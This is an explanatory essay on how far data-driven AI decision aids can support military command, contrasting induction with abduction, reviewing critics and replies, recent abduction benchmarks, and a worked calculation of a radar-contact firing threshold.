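# Military command decisions under ambiguity: what data-driven AI can decide and what depends on interpretation and definition

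## Command decisions, ambiguity and three kinds of inference

A command decision is a choice, by someone with military authority, about what forces are to do, why, and at what risk. Commanders make these choices with incomplete information, often in a hurry, and against an enemy who tries to mislead them. Staff officers have long helped by gathering reports and making calculations. Armed forces now also use decision aids, which are software that informs or recommends a decision for which a person remains responsible. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many past examples instead of following rules written by people. This method works well when a new case resembles past ones. People disagree about how much it can help a commander who cannot yet tell what kind of situation they are facing, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some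 terms from military doctrine and logic.

### What a commander decides

*Mission Command* (2019), the US Army's manual on how commanders exercise authority, divides decision-making into a science of war and an art of war. The science includes movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects, because a staff can reduce them to numbers and tables. Uncertainty about the enemy, the effect of leadership and the complexity of an operation belong to the art, and the Army expects good commanders to spend most of their attention on it. For example, a staff can calculate how long a tank company needs to reach a valley, but the commander has to judge whether the valley is worth sending one.

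The line between the art and the science of command may not match the line between what people must do and what machines can do. The Army comes close to treating the two as the same when it says that command depends on actions only human beings can perform. But it gives no argument for this, and its own description of intuition suggests otherwise. Intuitive decisions are faster than analytic ones and usually produce an acceptable plan rather than the best one. They normally involve recognising patterns from experience, and machine learning also recognises patterns from past cases. Some of the art may therefore be learnable by machines, while some of the science, such as a table of movement rates, needs no learning at all.

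Under Army regulations, command belongs to an individual, never to a group or institution, and that individual alone is responsible for what the unit does or fails to do. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates and staff officers, but they remain accountable.

### One operation, step by step

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, begins with a hypothetical case. Sensors detect a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. A person or a program has to identify what type they are and whose they are. A pattern-recognition model then flags their spacing as odd, because it is too wide for a defence and too irregular for an attack.

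The soldiers in the operations centre now begin to interpret the formation. They suggest that it may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences, long-range artillery or a command post. They set the model to search for electromagnetic signals, supply vehicles and patterns of communication that would fit one explanation or the other.

If they come to favour the second idea, the commander still has to choose an aim. It could be to destroy the vehicles, pin them in place, or leave them alone and watch until they reveal what they are guarding. The choice depends on the purpose of the whole operation, so the sensor data cannot settle it. The commander sets out that purpose and the desired end in a short statement, called the commander's intent, so that subordinates can work out their own actions from it.

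Once the aim is set, the staff compares courses of action, which are proposed plans for achieving it. In the analytic method in US Army doctrine, the staff generates several plans, scores each against a set of criteria and picks the best. According to the Army, the method's disadvantages include the time it takes and the need for clearly established criteria. Software needs such criteria too, because someone must decide how much a lost hour counts against a lost crew before a person or a program can rank the plans. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then authorises a plan, and a military lawyer checks that it is legal. After a strike, intelligence officers assess the physical damage to the target, whether the target still functions, and how its loss affects the wider enemy system. Their findings inform the next decision.

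The Army's targeting cycle runs "decide, detect, deliver, assess". In the first step, before anyone looks for targets, the staff lists the ones worth attacking and the standards a sighting must meet. But real operations also involve vehicles that nobody expected, which Pfaff calls a dynamic target. They have no clear priority and no weapons set aside for them, and the staff must arrange the coordination while the enemy moves. Saying "the commander decides" is also somewhat simplified, because the Army's targeting manual lists 26 roles in the cycle, so many people have shaped the question before it reaches the commander.

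### Induction, deduction and abduction

Induction is inference from observed cases to a general pattern or to the next case. In Pfaff's illustration, every time the enemy's combat vehicles have moved in a V formation, they have attacked; these vehicles are moving in a V; therefore they are about to attack. More cases bring more confidence, but never certainty. Machine learning is largely induction on a very large scale. In the valley, the first useful finding, that the spacing is unusual, comes from induction. A model can flag the spacing only because it has ordinary formations to compare it with. But if the enemy has never spaced vehicles like this before, there are no earlier cases from which to predict what happens next.

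Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the accepted rules and facts are true. Suppose the commander's orders forbid a strike on anything that only one sensor has seen, and only one sensor has seen these vehicles. Then nobody may fire yet, and more data about enemy habits would not change that. Deduction depends on the exact wording of its rules, as Pfaff accidentally demonstrates. He first imagines knowing that *only* supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys, so a three-axle truck in a convoy must be a supply truck. But when he sets out the argument in formal steps, he changes the premise to say that *all* supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys. The conclusion no longer follows, since a mobile command post might also have three axles and travel in a convoy. This small slip would be serious in a rule that selects targets.

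Abduction is inference from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema. When someone observes a surprising fact that would be unremarkable if a certain hypothesis were true, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. In the valley, the surprising fact is the spacing of the vehicles, which would be equally unremarkable if they were guarding an air-defence battery or staging a feint. Later in the monograph, Pfaff adds that vehicles unusually far apart may have spread out to avoid detection. Under Peirce's schema, there is reason to suspect each of these three explanations.

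Peirce held that the three forms of inference work in sequence. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction derives testable consequences from it, and induction evaluates the hypothesis by how many of those consequences hold. If there is a working air-defence battery behind those vehicles, it should have a radar that transmits when it searches the sky, and trucks should bring it missiles. The soldiers look for the radar signal and the trucks. Finding either supports the hypothesis, and a long search that finds neither counts against it.

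Peirce used "abduction" to mean forming hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it to mean a way of justifying them, by inferring that the best available explanation is true or probably true. The philosopher Igor Douven sets out this modern sense in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). He distinguishes it from induction, which relies only on observed frequencies. Abduction relies on how well something explains the facts, though frequencies may be part of the evidence. The distinction is not settled, and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special kind of abduction.

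Both senses matter for machines, because choosing among explanations and thinking of them in the first place may be quite different abilities. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that Peirce's schema covers less than Peirce wanted, because the hypothesis already appears in the second premise and so must have occurred to someone before the inference began. The soldiers can use the schema to judge when an idea deserves a test, but it does not explain how anyone came to think of an air-defence battery. This gap is relevant to the claim by critics of military AI that war requires abduction and that learning from data cannot supply it.

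New information can also easily overturn abductive conclusions. If the staff learns that an air strike destroyed the enemy's fuel convoy yesterday, the best explanation of the spacing may be that the vehicles stopped one by one as they ran out of fuel. The explanation can change in this way even though none of the earlier evidence was wrong. A valid deduction, by contrast, still holds when new facts emerge, as long as its premises remain true.

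### Uncertainty and ambiguity

Uncertainty means not knowing which of several defined possibilities is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that the staff has settled on two explanations for a group of vehicles, a guarded air-defence battery and a feint, and gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. A sensor then picks up a radar signal. The staff estimates the chance of such a signal at 80 per cent if the battery is there and 20 per cent if the vehicles are a feint. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing 0.48 by the total of 0.56 gives a probability of about 86 per cent that the battery is there. Better sensors and more data will generally reduce the remaining uncertainty.

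Then a lieutenant suggests that the enemy has parked the vehicles around a cheap transmitter that imitates a battery, in order to draw a strike. The staff gives this explanation a probability of 25 per cent and reduces the other two in proportion, to 45 and 30. If the transmitter produces the signal as often as a real radar would, the same calculation on the same signal now gives the battery about 58 per cent and the decoy 32. The earlier figure of 86 per cent was calculated correctly, but from a list of explanations that left out the decoy. With that list, more signals of the same sort would only have pushed the figure closer to 100.

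The lieutenant exposed ambiguity, which is not knowing what the evidence means or which possibilities to consider. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that inference to the best explanation may pick "the best of a bad lot". As Douven observes, people can hardly ever consider every potential explanation. Unlike astronomers studying planets, commanders also face an enemy with good reason to make the true explanation hard to think of.

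Pfaff points out that a relevant new fact can widen the range of reasonable probabilities, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose the staff can defend an estimate of 58 per cent that an enemy battery is in the valley, and then intercepts a radio message that mentions one there. If the message is genuine, the battery is almost certainly there. If the enemy planted it, the battery is probably somewhere else, and nobody can assign a probability to a plant. The staff might now defend any estimate from 20 to 95 per cent.

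Pfaff borrows a related distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles have a right answer, which more data and computing power help to find. His examples are identifying a vehicle type and matching a signal to a known emitter. Mysteries involve things like intent and deception, and it can be hard to recognize the solution even after finding it. Puzzles and mysteries correspond roughly to uncertainty and ambiguity. Identifying a tank is normally a puzzle, but it stops being one if the enemy has started to field inflatable tanks and nobody on the staff has heard of them.

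### Four types of decision aid

Image classifiers work at the identification step. They take a picture or other sensor reading and return a label with a probability, such as "tank, 93 per cent". A person can often check the label against the picture and so build up a record of how often the classifier is right. A good record can still mislead. Pfaff retells a well-known case in which a classifier separated huskies from wolves with great success, but researchers found that it was responding to snow in the background.

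Data-fusion platforms combine many feeds so that everything known about a vehicle or unit is in one place. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison measures staffing and doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones. Combatant commands, the top American military headquarters for each region or function, now use such systems around the world.

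Given a map, a set of vehicles and a goal, planning algorithms follow explicit rules to work out routes and timings or to match weapons to targets. Much of what they do is therefore deduction, and their results depend on whether the map, the rules and the goal are right.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. They can summarise reports, suggest what an enemy may be doing and draft whole courses of action. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, describes developers who advertise them for both analysing battlefield data and acting on it. A plan drafted by a language model can look just like one based on calculation. Pfaff gives the example of Scale Donovan, a commercial planning tool that he says lacks computational and geospatial functions, so its answers about terrain or movement rates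 are guesses. This is a fault in particular products more than in language models generally, since developers can connect a model to a route calculator that does that part. An officer therefore needs to know which parts of a plan were calculated and which the language model generated. A language model's reading of enemy intent is even harder to check, because there may be no picture to compare it with.

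### Three questions that debate often merges

People arguing about AI in command tend to treat three questions as one: whether a decision can be learned from past cases, whether a machine can make it well by any method, and who has the authority to make it. The answers can differ for a single decision.

Learning from past cases depends on how many there are and how closely the new case resembles them. *AI for Military Decision Making*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Such learning is therefore promising for identifying vehicle types but poorly suited to detecting novel deceptions. A machine may still suit a decision that nobody could learn from past cases. A route planner needs no history of earlier journeys, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing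 program, used trial and error to find strategies that it had not seen in human play. However, Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and the case of the vehicles in the valley has neither. Predicting what the enemy will do also does not settle how bad each possible mistake would be, which is a matter of judgement.

Authority is a separate matter. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised that humans would always have the final say over what to shoot and when. That commitment concerns who decides, and it would apply whether the software was better or worse than his officers. It also covers only the last step. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that these systems structure the decision before the human enters it. An officer who chooses among three ways to strike the vehicles has exercised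 real authority, but may never have learned that waiting and watching was a fourth option.

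## The argument that machine learning cannot supply the reasoning war requires

Many critics of military AI object that the software makes mistakes, or that it is wrong to let a machine kill. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two scholars of international relations, object to something more basic. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies, they argue that machine learning performs the wrong kind of inference for command, however well it performs it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

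1. Command decisions require abduction.
2. Machine learning performs induction.
3. Neither kind of inference can stand in for the other.
4. Therefore more data or more computing power will not make machine learning fit for command.

The conclusion covers tactics as well as strategy, so it applies to a captain in the contested valley as much as to a general at headquarters. Hunter and Bowen do not reject every military use of AI. The notes for their later interview on the podcast Angry Planet, *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, list "the very real military uses of AI" among the topics. But the notes also list the claim that targeting is a command decision, and much of the software now in headquarters is there to help with targeting.

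Hunter and Bowen's argument depends heavily on what they mean by abduction. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College quote their definitions in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Induction is "deciding based on predictions drawn from prior observation", and abduction is "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". Both definitions describe ways of deciding, whereas Peirce's abduction ends earlier, with a reason to suspect that something is true. Staff officers who suspect that the vehicles in the valley are guarding an air-defence battery have made an abduction in Peirce's sense but have not yet decided anything.

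Command obviously requires abduction if the word simply means deciding without knowing, but a machine that picked plans at random would also meet that definition, so it cannot show what machines lack. Hunter and Bowen also object that command takes several kinds of inference and the judgement to know when to use each, and that AI has no judgement. This objection could hold even for a machine that was excellent at explaining evidence. The argument about induction and abduction requires Peirce's sense of "abduction", or the modern sense of inferring the best explanation, and it is fairest to test it in those terms.

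### Clausewitz, Hume and Larson

The claim about what war demands is based on *On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, discusses the parts of Clausewitz's thinking that are relevant to AI. Clausewitz distrusted numerical strength as a guide to who would win, because it leaves out courage, the will to fight and the quality of the commander. He stressed that each side reacts to the other, so neither can foresee the effects of its own actions. He also thought much of the information in war was unreliable or wrong. Gallitelli concludes that past experience cannot be used to predict when an enemy will do something unconventional. His examples are the German mobile offensives that began in 1939 and Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion in 2022.

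But Clausewitz also wrote that "superiority of numbers is the most common element in victory". The military historian Christopher Lawrence, whom Gallitelli cites, drew on a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 and found force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates useful for explaining who won. Gallitelli counts induction from recent enemy operations among the foundations of military intelligence. So it seems safe to say that *some* command decisions require abduction. If machines cannot do it, that is enough reason to keep a person in charge of those decisions, but it does not show that AI has little to offer command in general.

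The problem of induction goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic cannot justify it, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Appealing to experience is circular, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it has so far assumes the point in question. More data does not help, since every new observation is also about the past. The difficulty is practical in war, where an enemy who learns that others read a V formation as the start of an attack can drive in a V and then stay put.

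But Hume's problem applies to commanders as well as machines. The soldiers think of an air-defence battery because they have learned that batteries are valuable and that armies guard valuable things, and they look for a radar signal because such batteries have had radars before. Without what they have learned from past cases, they could neither form the hypothesis nor test it. Hume thought that people form expectations by habit, without any rational guarantee, and they manage well enough most of the time. His problem is whether induction can be justified, and people can use induction successfully without solving it, as engineers do when they build safe bridges.

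Hunter and Bowen take their distinction between people and machines from Erik Larson, a computer scientist whose book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) they credit as the initial inspiration for their article. Larson matched Peirce's three kinds of inference to the history of AI: older programs automated deduction, machine learning automates induction, and nobody knows how to program abduction, which draws on a vast amount of ordinary knowledge and a sense of what is relevant. Hunter and Bowen repeat Larson's view that no known research programme leads to a general AI.

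Hunter and Bowen make a stronger claim than Larson, who attacked the belief that human-level AI is inevitable but left open whether it is possible. Larson's point that nobody knew how to program abduction describes the state of the science in 2021. Hunter and Bowen's "never" is partly a play on a Gilbert and Sullivan song, but they also seriously hold that more data and computing power cannot solve the problem. To support that claim, they need a reason to think that no amount of training could produce abduction, which is much more than Larson gives them.

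### Barry's "bounded novelty theorem"

Hunter and Bowen submitted their article in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barry and Wilcox extend the argument to generative AI. They hold that generative models can do induction but not abduction. They also expect models trained on existing knowledge to tend to suppress novel recommendations just when circumstances are new. They would still combine generative models with rule-following programs and use the result to calculate a brigade's fuel and ammunition, analyse targets and terrain, and draft basic courses of action one or two days ahead.

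They cite "Barry's bounded novelty theorem" in support, which they say shows that generative AI is unreliable and inconsistent. Barry explained the theorem on The Convergence, a US Army podcast. He said that when a person works with an AI system, the only truly novel information comes from the person. The machine's training data is static and closed, he argued, so the more novel the input, the more the machine destroys quality and novelty. He cited eight years of work, about 240,000 data points and more than 15,000 "falsification studies" as evidence.

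Barry describes an empirical hypothesis with some tests behind it, not a theorem in the usual sense. A theorem is proved from stated assumptions. No amount of data can prove one, and once it is proved, falsification studies are pointless. Barry himself called his claim a "theory" in the same conversation. He also assumed his conclusion, since he began from the statement that only human beings have true novelty.

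Proving that machine learning cannot produce novel ideas would require a workable definition of novelty, which is hard to find. If an idea is novel whenever it does not appear in the training data, language models produce novelty all the time, since most of their longer sentences have never appeared anywhere. If an idea is novel only when nobody could reach it by combining and extending what was already known, machines may fail the test, but perhaps most human inventions do too. The podcast gives other reasons for caution. Barry told his hosts that generative AI forgets what it has read after 11 or 20 words, yet the war game he had brought ran on GPT-4, which could work with thousands of words at a time.

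### Two replies: Pfaff and Payne

Pfaff, who also writes for the Army War College, nearly reverses Hunter and Bowen's argument. He says older targeting systems, which lack AI, rely almost exclusively on observation and induction. AI-enabled systems do those things too, but Pfaff considers them particularly valuable for abduction because they detect anomalies, generate candidate explanations and refine them as evidence arrives. He thinks this help matters more than speed because commanders often have to act before an ambiguity is resolved.

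Pfaff's own example supports a weaker claim. After flagging the odd spacing in the valley, the model searches earlier intelligence reports for a precedent, unprompted, and updates its analysis as more sensor data comes in. But both hypotheses come from the soldiers. Hunter and Bowen could accept every step of this. One would expect an inductive machine to search for precedents, and in the case that worries them most, a deception nobody has tried before, it would find none. Pfaff might not mind, because in the monograph and in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), a commentary from the same month, he is mainly concerned with how well people and machines together fit their environment. But then the team does the abduction, and the example does not show whether the machine could do the part that Larson thought nobody could program.

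*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) similarly proposes that designers build decision aids around the user's own abductive reasoning, rather than aids that issue a recommendation and then explain it. In the valley, such an aid might set out the evidence for and against each explanation on the soldiers' list. It would be useful even if Hunter and Bowen were entirely right, but it would not help the soldiers find an explanation missing from the list.

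Kenneth Payne, a strategic theorist at King's College London who has since tested language models in simulated crises, defended machine strategy in *I, Warbot* (2021), before Hunter and Bowen wrote. Their notes return to the book repeatedly, and complain that Payne calls some aspects of war "less bounded" but elsewhere treats war as a whole as unbounded. The two statements can be reconciled, since war may have no fixed limits while some problems within it do, such as a duel between two aircraft or the choice of a supply route. A machine that solved such problems very well could change what a commander can attempt, and so affect strategy, without understanding the war as a whole. This defence leaves out the step of recognising which problem one is facing, which was the difficult part in the valley.

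Hunter and Bowen also fault Payne for not addressing undecidability, which they call the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure can give the right answer in every instance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop is undecidable, and Hunter and Bowen cite a later proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to contain this problem. But many instances of an undecidable problem can still be easy to solve, and programmers regularly prove that particular programs will stop. There is also no evidence that people can solve undecidable problems in general, so if war contains such problems, they limit generals as well as machines.

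### Whether inductive training allows only inductive reasoning

The premise that machine learning performs induction rests on a confusion between how engineers make a system and what the system does afterwards. Training a language model is induction on a huge scale, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers to make the model better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. But that text includes medical diagnoses, accident reports and detective stories. To continue an accident report well, a model has to produce a cause that fits the wreckage. Natural selection, similarly, preserves only what has reproduced successfully in the past, yet it produced brains that can think up explanations.

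The general principle that inductive training allows only inductive reasoning is hard to defend, because it would also rule out deduction, which at least one machine-learning system can do. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes deductive proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A defender of the principle could reasonably answer that the model only guessed at the steps and Lean did the deducing. But if guessing plus checking counts as deduction, then a machine that guesses at explanations and a staff that tests them together perform abduction, which is roughly what Pfaff says. The defender could instead concede that machines can deduce and argue only that they cannot perform abduction. That argument rests on Larson's observation that nobody had found a way to program abduction,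 which has to be checked against what later systems can do.

Induction and abduction may not be distinct enough for the argument to work. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, compares the kinds of inference on standard logical properties. It finds that induction and abduction share the same properties, unlike deduction, because both reach conclusions that go beyond their premises and that new information can overturn. *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data* (2022) goes further and argues that machine learning has always been abduction, because the learner starts with observations and no hypothesis and has to find a pattern that accounts for them.

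*Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (2023) describes a more useful distinction, drawn by Luca Console and Lorenza Saitta. In their view, induction and abduction both explain things, but an inductive hypothesis extends to cases nobody has observed, while an abductive one supplies an unobserved fact about a particular case. "Vehicles in a V are about to attack" is inductive, and "these vehicles are guarding a battery" is abductive. Console and Saitta allow that the two overlap. An image classifier that labels a blurred shape as a tank, for example, supplies an unobserved fact about one object by using a pattern learned from many others. This is far from the reasoning of a military genius, but it suggests that abduction comes in degrees, and that the way to test how much of it a system can do is to give it something to explain.

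### How well language models explain evidence

An early test, in 2020, gave a language model two observations from a short story and asked which of two possible events in between would explain them. According to *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025), the model chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time and people 91.4 per cent. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) used 50 items from the same collection in November 2026, and Gemini-3.8-Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, got 94 per cent of them right. The gap has closed, although 50 items are too few to show that the model beats people, and some of the answers may have been in its training data.

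Choosing between explanations is easier for language models than proposing them. *AbductionBench* tests eight models on 27 datasets, some of which come in two versions, one that supplies candidate explanations and one in which the model must propose its own. On the short stories, the average score across models fell from 84.5 per cent when they chose to 38.2 per cent when they had to propose. On a second collection, about everyday causes, it fell from 82.8 to 47.5. This fits Frankfurt's point that recognising a good hypothesis is different from thinking of one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for assessing AI abilities, treats the generation of new hypotheses as a key feature of abduction, so the lower scores may be more relevant.

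The difference is probably smaller than it appears, however. A model choosing between two options can get half of them right by guessing. When it proposes its own explanation, another language model marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference explanation. If the reference for the valley had been "air-defence battery", the lieutenant who suggested a decoy transmitter would have scored nothing, although that was the most valuable suggestion.

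The part of *AbductionBench* closest to intelligence work concerns cyber attacks. The model receives between 15 and 25 pieces of evidence about a hacking group over four to six rounds, and after each round it names a group as responsible. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. The published figures imply that the first name was wrong in 326 runs, and that only 7 of those ended with the right one. The smallest model changed its answer more often, in 48 per cent of its runs, but never reached the correct group.

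Other tests in the benchmark let the model choose what to ask next, as a doctor does with a patient. The soldiers made a similar choice when they decided to look for radar signals and supply trucks. The share of relevant questions fell as the cases went on, from 52 to 25 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash, though this is partly because only the harder cases last that long.

These results are worrying for a headquarters, because a staff that fits every later report to its first explanation is easy to deceive. But they do not show what the best systems can do, because Salimi and colleagues tested no top-tier models. In the attribution and questioning tasks, they also ran each case only once and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or minimized it in the one model where it could not be switched off. Their main results include no scores for people, and human analysts are also known to cling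 to first impressions. The results show that several mid-range models in 2026 could produce explanations but were bad at giving them up. This differs from the failing Hunter and Bowen described, and there is no obvious reason why better training could not reduce it.

### Unfamiliar games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing for ideas that a system could not have memorised. It consists of game-like environments with no instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to explore, build a model of how the environment works, infer the goal, and plan. The player therefore goes through something like Peirce's sequence, from surprise to guess to test. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

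When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark about discovery in games, cites a July post in which OpenAI reported that enabling two settings tripled its scores. A low score can therefore come from the software around a model as well as from the model itself, so the March results cannot prove a permanent limit.

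It is harder to say how much of this is abduction. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that systematically records which game states it has visited and which actions it has tried. On the early preview tasks, where the leading AI models had scored nothing, it did far better than the best language models of the time. At least in that early form, part of the test therefore rewarded patient searching, and a high score does not show whether a model formed good hypotheses or searched thoroughly.

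Work on open mathematical problems is better evidence of whether AI can produce new ideas. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic test scores them, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. This result is hard to reconcile with Barry's claim that all true novelty comes from the human user. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, is more consistent with his claim, because people wrote the outline of its program and a language model filled in only the part that ranked the points. In 2023 it found a cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line, that was larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

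### Explanations that nobody can check

In mathematics and ARC-AGI-3, unlike in war, a system can easily and reliably find out that a guess is wrong. A model working on a proof can make ten thousand bad guesses and use up only computing time, because Lean will reject every one. A player in an ARC environment can press a button and see what happens. The rules stay the same between attempts, and nobody is changing them to mislead the player. Under these conditions, a system can make up for mediocre ideas by trying many of them.

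In the valley, testing a hypothesis takes time and may show the enemy what the staff is interested in. Firing on the vehicles to see what they are guarding can kill people, and the test cannot be repeated. The enemy may also have planted the evidence. A good deception gives the observer clues whose best explanation is false, so a system that reliably inferred the best explanation would be reliably fooled unless it also assessed where the clues came from. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Developers training a model on past command decisions would therefore have trouble determining which ones to mark as correct.

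Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to progress in reading an enemy's intentions, and Hunter and Bowen's doubts about command can remain reasonable even though much of the logic behind them has failed. Machines can apparently form new hypotheses, but nobody has shown that they form good ones when an opponent controls the evidence and no one checks the answers.

Commanders may not be good at this either. Both of Gallitelli's examples of unpredictable war, 1939 and 2022, surprised experienced people. He also cites Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands as cases in which flawed intelligence affected the result. None of the four involved machine learning. A fair test of the claim that command needs a human mind would give officers and models the same misleading reports, including some planted by an opposing team, and compare how soon each flagged possible deception.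 It would also have to count false alarms, because suspecting every report can also leave a staff helpless.

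## Separating prediction from judgement, with a worked calculation

Even if the soldiers in the valley could learn from a machine exactly what the vehicles were guarding, the commander would still have to decide what to do. Hunter and Bowen ask what kind of inference a machine performs, while the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay ask which part of a decision it takes over. The second question is easier to work with, partly because one can put numbers on it.

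### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data come from sensors and reports. Prediction, in the statistical sense, fills in missing information from the available data, so it includes identifying the aircraft that produced a radar echo as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgement is deciding what matters and how much, and action is carrying out the choice. Recent AI has mainly made prediction easier. Lindsay illustrates the difference between prediction and judgement in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). A forecasting system can give the probability of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet and dislikes carrying one.

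Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that as AI makes prediction easier, demand for human judgement will rise, much as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper. There will be many more predictions, and somebody has to decide what each one is for. They point to two earlier changes in warfare. Machines took over much of the moving and shooting, and later digital sensors took over much of the watching. Each time, armies needed more human work elsewhere, for example in larger headquarters. They conclude that relying on AI will make people more important in war.

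They do expect full automation where people can settle the judgement beforehand. Lindsay's test is whether someone can write the decision as "if X then Y" and has enough data to tell X from everything else. A Georgia Tech article on the research gives the example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose driverless trucks need little human help unless something blocks the road. Settling a judgement beforehand moves authority upwards, because one senior officer's decision governs thousands of cases. Where nobody can settle it beforehand, the people nearest the event, who may be quite junior, have to judge each case.

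How much a machine can help therefore depends on the data and on how difficult the judgement is. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument, combine the two in a grid:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Automation has the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
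| Difficult judgement | People and machines work as a team (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Three of these cells contain kinds of work, but "targeting error" is a kind of failure. By this, Goldfarb and Lindsay mean autonomous weapons with clear goals but poor data, which fire on civilians or friendly troops as a result. In intelligence and planning, there are plenty of reports, but they may stop being relevant when the mission changes, and a person has to notice when that happens.

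The essay places tasks in the grid by argument, without measuring how well software performs them, and a task can move between cells as conditions change. Logistics, for example, is in the easiest cell because peacetime bureaucracies give it a clear structure. An army whose depots are under fire has worse records and must also choose which units go without ammunition.

Lindsay later compared war with eight conditions for successful machine learning drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He found only one that war seems to meet fairly easily, a tolerance for error, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. But nobody tolerates much error in a hostage rescue or with nuclear weapons. Some of the conditions are now out of date, such as the one that the task should need no long chains of reasoning, since language models now handle many tasks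 that do. The conditions that require clear goals, and an environment that stays stable while the machine learns, are still as hard to meet in war as they were.

### A hypothetical air-defence case

Suppose, with invented figures, that a warship's radar is tracking aircraft over a busy stretch of sea, and that 2 per cent of them are about to attack the ship. A classifier flags 95 per cent of the attackers and 3 per cent of the other aircraft.

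Out of 10,000 contacts, 200 are attackers, and the classifier flags 190 of them, or 95 per cent. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 other aircraft. Because attackers are rare, they make up only 39 per cent of the 484 flagged contacts (190 ÷ 484). Of the 9,516 contacts without a flag, 10 are attackers, or about 0.1 per cent. A tired officer could easily take a flag to mean a 95 per cent chance of attack, when the chance is 39 per cent.

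These figures are all predictions, and they do not settle whether to fire at a flagged contact. The captain can make two mistakes. Let W be the cost of a wrong shot, at an aircraft that was not attacking, and M the cost of a missed attacker. Assume for simplicity that correct choices cost nothing. If the chance that a contact is an attacker is p, the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × W and the expected cost of holding fire is p × M. Firing is better when

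(1 − p) × W < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

The right-hand side is the firing threshold, p*. It depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so the captain does not need to put an absolute value on a life or a ship.

Two hypothetical captains have the same radar and the same classifier. One is patrolling near a neutral country that might enter the war if it lost an airliner, so she counts a wrong shot as three times as bad as a missed attacker. Her threshold for firing is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The other is escorting a ship with two thousand soldiers aboard, so he counts a missed attacker as twice as bad as a wrong shot. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 per cent. If a flagged contact has a 39 per cent chance of being an attacker, she should hold fire and he should shoot. Both have read the data correctly, but they weigh the two errors differently,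 so they will disagree about any contact between 33 and 75 per cent.

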